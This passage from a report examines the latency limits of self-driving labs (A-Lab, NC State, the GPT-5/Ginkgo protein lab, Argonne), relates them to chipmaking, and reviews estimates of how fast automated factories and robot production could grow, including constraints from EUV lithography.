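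Slow reactions also caused most of the failures, affecting 11 of the 17 compounds that the lab clearly failed to make. When the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more compounds. The A-Lab's software couldn't initiate either treatment.

Models trained on published recipes supplied the successful recipe for 30 of the 36 compounds, and the lab's feedback loop found the other six by learning from failed attempts. Most of the lab's success therefore came from knowledge that earlier chemists had gained through experiments.

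The original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined these and two more that the A-Lab's researchers had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new. The main problem was disorder, in which two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. The calculations assign each element its own positions, but real crystals are often disordered, and X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look almost the same. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, and that automated analysis of X-ray patterns wasn't yet reliable.

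In 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, which explains that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. The researchers reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the reanalysis. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. The researchers also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

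The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can make compounds from a list, but withdraws the claim that those compounds were discoveries. It doesn't fully resolve the dispute about disorder, because the A-Lab counts a partly disordered version of its target as a success. The experiments took 17 days, and correcting the published account of their results took more than two years.

The same confusion can affect other AI systems. Microsoft's MatterGen proposed an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but Juelsholt (2025) points out in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the sample chemists made was disordered. A faster lab would produce more such samples for experts to check, unless the automated analysis also improved.

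Researchers at Berkeley have since extended the A-Lab to materials that air would spoil. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide* (2026) describes a version in which robots work inside a sealed, air-free box and an AI agent plans the experiments.

### Measuring during the reaction

Some of the delay in an experiment comes from waiting to take a measurement. At North Carolina State University, a self-driving lab makes quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals whose colour depends on their size. The ingredients flow through a heated tube, and the crystals grow larger the longer they stay in it. Earlier labs of this kind set a flow rate and waited for the output to settle before measuring it. For a ten-minute reaction, each measurement required a wait of 20 to 30 minutes, the lab's head, Milad Abolhasani, says in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving”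 Labs* (2025).

The new method changes the flow gradually and measures the crystals' colour continuously. Each portion of fluid has spent slightly longer in the tube than the one before, and a formula gives each portion's time in the tube. Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, found that the results matched those of ordinary experiments to within 1%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the time saved. Suppose a researcher wants results for reaction times of one to seven minutes, in one-minute steps. If the output takes three times the reaction time to settle, seven separate experiments take 84 minutes. One continuous run takes about 19 minutes and also gives results for all the times in between.

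By Alsaiari's count, 15 ordinary experiments give 15 data points, while 15 continuous runs of the same length give at least 720. Only the reaction time changes within a run, while the other five settings, including the temperatures and the proportions of the ingredients, stay fixed. The lab therefore still tests only 15 combinations of those five settings, so it doesn't gain 48 times as much information. AIChE gives more modest figures of ten times as much data and exploration at least three times as fast.

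NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports that the lab then identified the best materials on its first try. Alsaiari's results are slightly weaker. The lab produced the right colour on its first try for all four targets, but it needed five experiments to find the purest version of three colours and ten for the fourth.

A better experimental method reduced latency here without any change to the chemistry. The method depends on a property that an instrument can measure in the moving liquid. The crystals still need their full time in the tube, so reaction time is now the limit.

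### Protein production at Ginkgo

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and tested them on plates with 384 small wells, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

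In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the lab reduced the cost per gram of protein from $698, the best published result, to $422, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The lab tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. Testing the mixtures one at a time, at 20 hours each, would have taken 67 years.

The work took six months because the robots tested thousands of mixtures in each of the six rounds. Six 20-hour incubations add up to five days, about 3% of that time. The share could be larger if the plates in a round didn't all run together, but waiting for the reaction clearly wasn't the main delay. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the last three rounds took two months, which is still about 20 days each.

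People did a lot of work between and during rounds. In the first round, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%, so Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions to help the robots dispense them accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, though most of the suggested enzymes weren't for sale. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, but because they had made these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's reasoning.

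The plates also imperfectly predicted the results of the final test. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, which staff filled by hand, but only 0.29 on the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe did just as well in the tubes but made 0.72 on the plates. A lab that relied on the plates alone would have ranked the second recipe far above the first.

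A newer model might need fewer rounds or detect a bad stock solution sooner. It would save much less time on preparing cell extract and loading the machines, unless robots did that work too.

### A battery lab without a closed loop

Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (*Navigating the path to autonomy*, 2026) at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States wanted to use a self-driving lab to find liquids in which the charged molecules of a certain type of battery would last a long time. The molecules take longer to break down in better liquids, so the best samples are also the slowest to test.

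Most of the work went into finding a suitable way to measure the breakdown. The researchers tried four methods:

- Electron paramagnetic resonance detects the charged molecules directly, but the instrument takes one sample at a time. Fifteen combinations had taken four months.
- Nuclear magnetic resonance needed only three to five minutes per reading, but each sample needed repeated readings, so the instrument could follow only about ten at once. The signals overlapped too much for software to interpret reliably.
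- Gas chromatography separated the products clearly but took 15 minutes per sample, and air leaked into the samples. One test needed 500 injections over 50 days.
- Optical plate readers tracked how the colour of the liquid faded. Two of them, in a nitrogen-filled box, could follow 768 samples a week.

The final method had several hundred times the throughput of the first, mainly because it could monitor many samples at once. But it gave less chemical detail and introduced new problems, as some of the liquids dissolved the plastic plates and droplets on the seals distorted the readings.

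Once measurement was fast enough, supplies limited the work. The researchers had to order more than half of the study's roughly 150 chemicals, often from small vendors, and remove dissolved gas by hand. The acceleration factor was only 2 to 3 against a well-designed random trial, and it fell as the researchers used up the available chemicals. They were still finding promising liquids when they stopped, but too rarely to justify the effort.

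The factor may be low because changing one atom can completely change how a molecule behaves. A model with more chemical knowledge might predict such changes better, but some of the benefit of choosing well is lost if the chemical takes weeks to arrive.

### From chemistry to chips

Each of these delays has a rough equivalent in chipmaking:

| Laboratory | What limited it | Nearest equivalent in chipmaking |
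|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | Slow reactions, then interpretation of X-ray patterns | Furnace steps, and measurements that fit more than one structure |
| North Carolina State | Waiting for the output to settle, then the reaction itself | Measuring a wafer only after a step has finished |
| Ginkgo | Preparing materials and improving the workflow between rounds | Preparing masks, materials and machines for a new trial |
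| Argonne | Slow breakdown and measurement, then supplies | Reliability tests, and obtaining pure new materials |

Fabs already have much of the automation that these laboratories are still building. More automated handling would therefore save less time in a fab than in a chemistry lab, and most of the remaining gain would come from choosing better experiments.

The results should carry over best to a single manufacturing step. Lam's etching problem had 11 settings, close to the ten in the largest problems that Adesiji and colleagues list. Their rule of 10 to 20 experiments per variable would give 110 to 220 experiments for such a recipe, compared with the hundred or so that engineers typically run. A complete chip process has hundreds of steps, and therefore far more variables than any of the listed benchmarks.

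An acceleration factor of 6 would also make process development less than six times as fast. If engineers need 12 full passes through the fab, one after another, at 12 weeks each, the work takes almost three years. A sixfold reduction in passes would cut that to less than six months. But a fab can test many variations in each pass, so better choices would reduce the number of wafers more reliably than the number of passes. If they reduced the number of passes threefold, as in the example with five machines, the work would still take 11 months.

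Chips also have to meet a much higher standard than the A-Lab's powders. The A-Lab stopped looking for a better recipe once the target material made up more than half of the powder, but a chipmaker also has to show that a recipe works almost every time.

North Carolina State's method may be the most useful for chipmakers to copy. If an etching machine could measure the depth of a hole throughout the process, engineers could learn from one wafer what would otherwise take several, each etched for a different time. They would still need a new test for each pressure or mixture of gases.

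## Estimates of how fast factories could reproduce themselves

A better recipe from a self-driving lab helps only if there are factories to use it, and people build factories slowly. If machines could do all the work of building and running factories, those factories could make the parts for more factories, and output could compound. An industrial explosion is a period in which this feedback makes physical production grow much faster than it did with human labour. It would extend Forethought's chip production loop to the rest of industry, including the steel, power and machinery that chipmaking depends on.

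### Closure

Closure is the share of a factory system's parts that the system can make itself. Suppose each factory contains 100 tonnes of equipment. Existing factories can make 99 tonnes of it, but the last tonne, which includes all the chips, comes from outside suppliers who deliver 1,000 tonnes a year. Despite 99% closure, the system can add at most 1,000 factories a year, however many it already has, so its growth is linear.

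The missing tonne doesn't limit growth while outside suppliers can keep up. But if the outside supply grew by 10% a year, the number of factories would eventually grow at about that rate too. The percentage can also be misleading, because chips weigh so little that a system could make 99.9% of a robot by weight without making any of its chips.

The world economy already makes all its own parts, but it can't manufacture workers. Robots controlled by AI could do their work. Growth would then depend on how quickly each industry could expand and whether the slowest could keep up with the rest.

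### From directed workers to self-reproducing machines

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect the growth to begin before there are many robots, with AI directing human workers. They estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average, and that AI guidance could bring most workers close to the best. Firms would also be better run, and people who had lost office jobs could move into manual work. They think these changes together might raise physical output about tenfold.

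If each worker produced four times as much and the number of workers doubled, output would rise eightfold, so a tenfold increase is plausible if both happen. One reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly. Another thought the estimate might be too low, because a few workers may be many times better than the rest. The gain would probably be smaller in a fab, where machines already do much of the work.

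Once robots can do all physical work, including making robots, the number of robots can compound. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with abundant AI but no better physical technology, the doubling time would be about a year, rather than a month or a decade.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase as robots become cheaper to make. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after roughly three doublings of production, and they guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. After 18 doublings, less than six years would have passed and the next doubling would take under six days. But a million robots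 would also have become about 260 billion, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the Earth might run out of room before robots could multiply that fast.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the fastest possible doubling time, days or weeks, is much more speculative. It rests on biology and on conjecture about nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that could build a wide range of structures. Small things can generally reproduce faster, partly because they have more surface for their weight through which to absorb material. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to rebuild an economy, so they look at animals with brains. In good conditions, fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks.

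But these animals have low closure. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, so its doubling time leaves out most of the production chain. Algae are a better comparison because they grow from light, water, air and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that they can't generate electricity, hold a stable large structure or move energy over long distances. Biology shows that fast self-reproduction is possible, but no organism makes anything like a lathe. Some readers objected that evolution may not have found the fastest design, so a doubling time from biology isn't a firm limit in either direction.

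### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast the whole system of industries could grow if machines did all the work and every industry reinvested its output. He calculates this from input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other, and companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment.

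A toy economy with two industries shows the method. It has 100 identical machines, which can either make steel or make more machines:

- A machine in the steel industry makes 20 tonnes a year.
- A machine in the machine industry makes one new machine a year, using 20 tonnes of steel.
- Ten of the 100 machines wear out each year.

With 50 machines in each industry, the economy makes 1,000 tonnes of steel, exactly enough for 50 new machines. Ten of them replace worn-out ones, so the stock rises to 140. If the new machines start work the next year, the economy grows by 40% a year and doubles in about two years. Any other division gives slower growth. With 60 machines making steel, only 40 can make machines, and 400 tonnes of steel are left over. With 40 making steel, there is enough steel for only 40 new machines.

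Binder solves the same problem for about 400 industries. For every product, the fastest steady growth rate g has to satisfy

output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out equipment + g · equipment in use

The result is called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no one to staff extra factories, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce.

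Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the full calculation, starting with free labour and adding costs one at a time. Replacing workers means building robots, at an assumed $30,000 each, and data centres to control them. The table gives the economy's doubling time in months, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Current operation | Staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the week |
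|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Doubling in about a year therefore requires nearly all output to go into growth. Binder argues that competition between firms and countries would push them to reinvest heavily. If two equal countries could each grow at up to 0.8 a year, and one reinvested all its output while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the second's production after two years.

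The calculation accounts for delays by raising the cost of materials that sit in an unfinished factory. If the economy grows at rate g, materials committed T years early cost e^(g·T) times as much as materials used immediately. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, which corresponds to the 14-month doubling time in the table, a six-month wait makes materials 34% more expensive. Builders don't need all the materials on the first day, so the average wait is about half the construction time.

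Even an average wait of two years for buildings and six months for equipment would lengthen the doubling time only to about 18 months. A two-year average wait corresponds to about four years of construction, which is how long Intel's fab in Ireland took. The doubling time can be shorter than the wait because one factory can supply materials for several others while they are being built. This is a good answer to the objection that factories take too long to build.

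Yearly doubling would not begin immediately, because the economy's mix of industries would first have to change. The fastest-growing economy would devote 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1.1% in the United States now, and nearly 7% to primary metals, compared with 0.6%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest route from today's economy that keeps consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months, but with realistic delays included, electricity and other utilities take about four years because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. The next doubling takes about two more years. These times start from full automation, so any years firms need to adopt the technology would be additional.

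### Robot production in the next few years

Before robots can build robots in large numbers, people have to build the first few million. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how quickly people could do this if robots suddenly became able to perform most manual work. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the contribution of robots building robots. Their estimates therefore cover only the start of an industrial explosion.

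Manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on that trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Denain and Rivière looked at how much earlier surges in demand sped up production. American production of fighter planes had been growing 1.25-fold a year and grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, so the yearly multiple rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was a little over 1.4. Denain and Rivière use the range from 1.4 to 2.2 because it covers the cases they consider most comparable, but their full list spans a wider range. The war in Ukraine raised the multiple for small attack drones by a factor of only 1.2, while American synthetic rubber production went from no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year.

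Building new factories causes an initial delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. Elsewhere a new plant usually takes at least two years, though converting a car factory can take six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

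The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year. If robot makers got all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

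This limit can rise because reducers need accuracy in micrometres, not nanometres, and can be made without a clean room. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could increase reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

Ten million robots is a small number compared with the billions of people who do physical work, but if production then doubled every year, five years' output would total 310 million. A robot that runs all week works about as many hours as four people, so those robots could do the work of more than a billion people. Reducers could delay an industrial explosion by several years, but they probably wouldn't prevent one.

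### Materials, energy and regulation

A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay objected that robot factories would need raw materials, and that the price of these would soar. The essay responds that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved mining. Another reader answered that people lived close to the limits of their land for most of history. The past therefore doesn't settle whether shortages would cap growth, especially growth much faster than any before.

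Binder replies by multiplying the equipment needed for mining and recalculating the growth rate. Realistic increases in the equipment needed for metals, two- to threefold for copper and less for iron, lower the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's stock of equipment would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching entirely to solar power with batteries, at costs projected for 2030, would reduce growth to 0.45 a year, a doubling time of about 18 months.

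One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers pointed out that solar power also limits growth, because a solar-powered economy can't reproduce faster than its panels generate the energy it took to make them. If that takes a year, the continuous growth rate can't exceed 100% a year, which means doubling every eight months. That allows yearly doubling but rules out doubling in weeks.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system that might reproduce much faster than one using today's panels. Those panels are heavy because they have to last for decades, so he replaces them with thin plastic films that last one year. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Once he adds the factories that make it and the time to build them, it could double in about 16 days.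 Some of the parts are unproven, including a battery catalyst that has to last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. The 16-day estimate also considers only the limit set by energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might be harder to expand.

Governments could forbid or slow such growth. Binder expects regulation to delay it but thinks stopping it everywhere would be very hard. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and a country that allowed one would soon be far richer and better armed than those that didn't. This argument is persuasive for steel and machinery but less so for leading-edge chips, because only ASML makes EUV machines, and export controls have kept them out of China for years despite China's strong incentive to get them.

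### Whether industry averages can describe leading-edge chips

Input-output analysis has a good record with ordinary materials. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. Averaging many firms together doesn't obviously exaggerate growth, since Binder's estimated growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.71 a year when he uses a coarser table with 71 industries.

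But the tables contain almost no information about EUV lithography. They date from 2017, two years before the first products with EUV-printed chips went on sale, and they cover American production, while ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands with German mirrors. Even a newer table would group these machines with simpler tools and record them in dollars, so it couldn't show that ASML is the only supplier.

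Binder's model implies that a small, slow industry needn't limit growth much. Suppose chipmaking tools are 0.1% of the economy's equipment by value, and their materials are tied up for five years. At a continuous growth rate of 0.59 per year, the wait makes the tools about 19 times as expensive, but they are still about 2% of the equipment's total value. An economy that plans ahead can start making the tools earlier and make more of them.

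This works only if the toolmakers can expand as fast as everything else. A rate of 0.59 means growth of 80% a year, but ASML plans to increase its capacity by 30%. If every machine in the toy economy needed one special part whose supply grew by 30% a year, the economy's growth would eventually fall from 40% to 30%. If suppliers could at first make twice as many parts as the economy needed, the shortage would begin only after about nine years. Chipmakers have no such spare capacity, since demand for EUV machines already exceeds supply.

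ASML's 30% yearly growth is already a response to a surge in demand, so applying the factors from wartime production may overstate how fast it could grow. Those factors would raise its yearly multiple from 1.3 to between 1.8 and 2.9. A stronger reason to expect faster growth is that robots and AI would relieve the shortage of skilled workers, including the specialists who make the mirrors. But the robots and AI would first have to learn those skills, and the mirrors would still take months to make.

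Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20 because machines couldn't, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a useful answer to the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model when most people can learn the remaining task, but former office workers couldn't quickly take over polishing EUV mirrors.

Most of the economy could keep growing without more EUV machines, because robots can use older kinds of chips. AI developers could use older chips too, but they would need more electricity and more wafers for the same computing power. A shortage of EUV machines would therefore slow the growth of AI computing more than general industrial growth.

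If lithography did keep pace with an economy growing by 80% a year, though, and the computing power from each exposure kept rising 1.3-fold a year, AI computing could grow about 2.3-fold a year even after AI had taken all the wafers it could from other products. That is slightly slower than the recent rate of 2.5-fold, but well above the 1.6-fold expected if the stock of EUV machines grew by only a quarter a year. So at the speeds Binder estimates, self-reproducing factories would do more to prolong the current growth in AI computing than to accelerate it.
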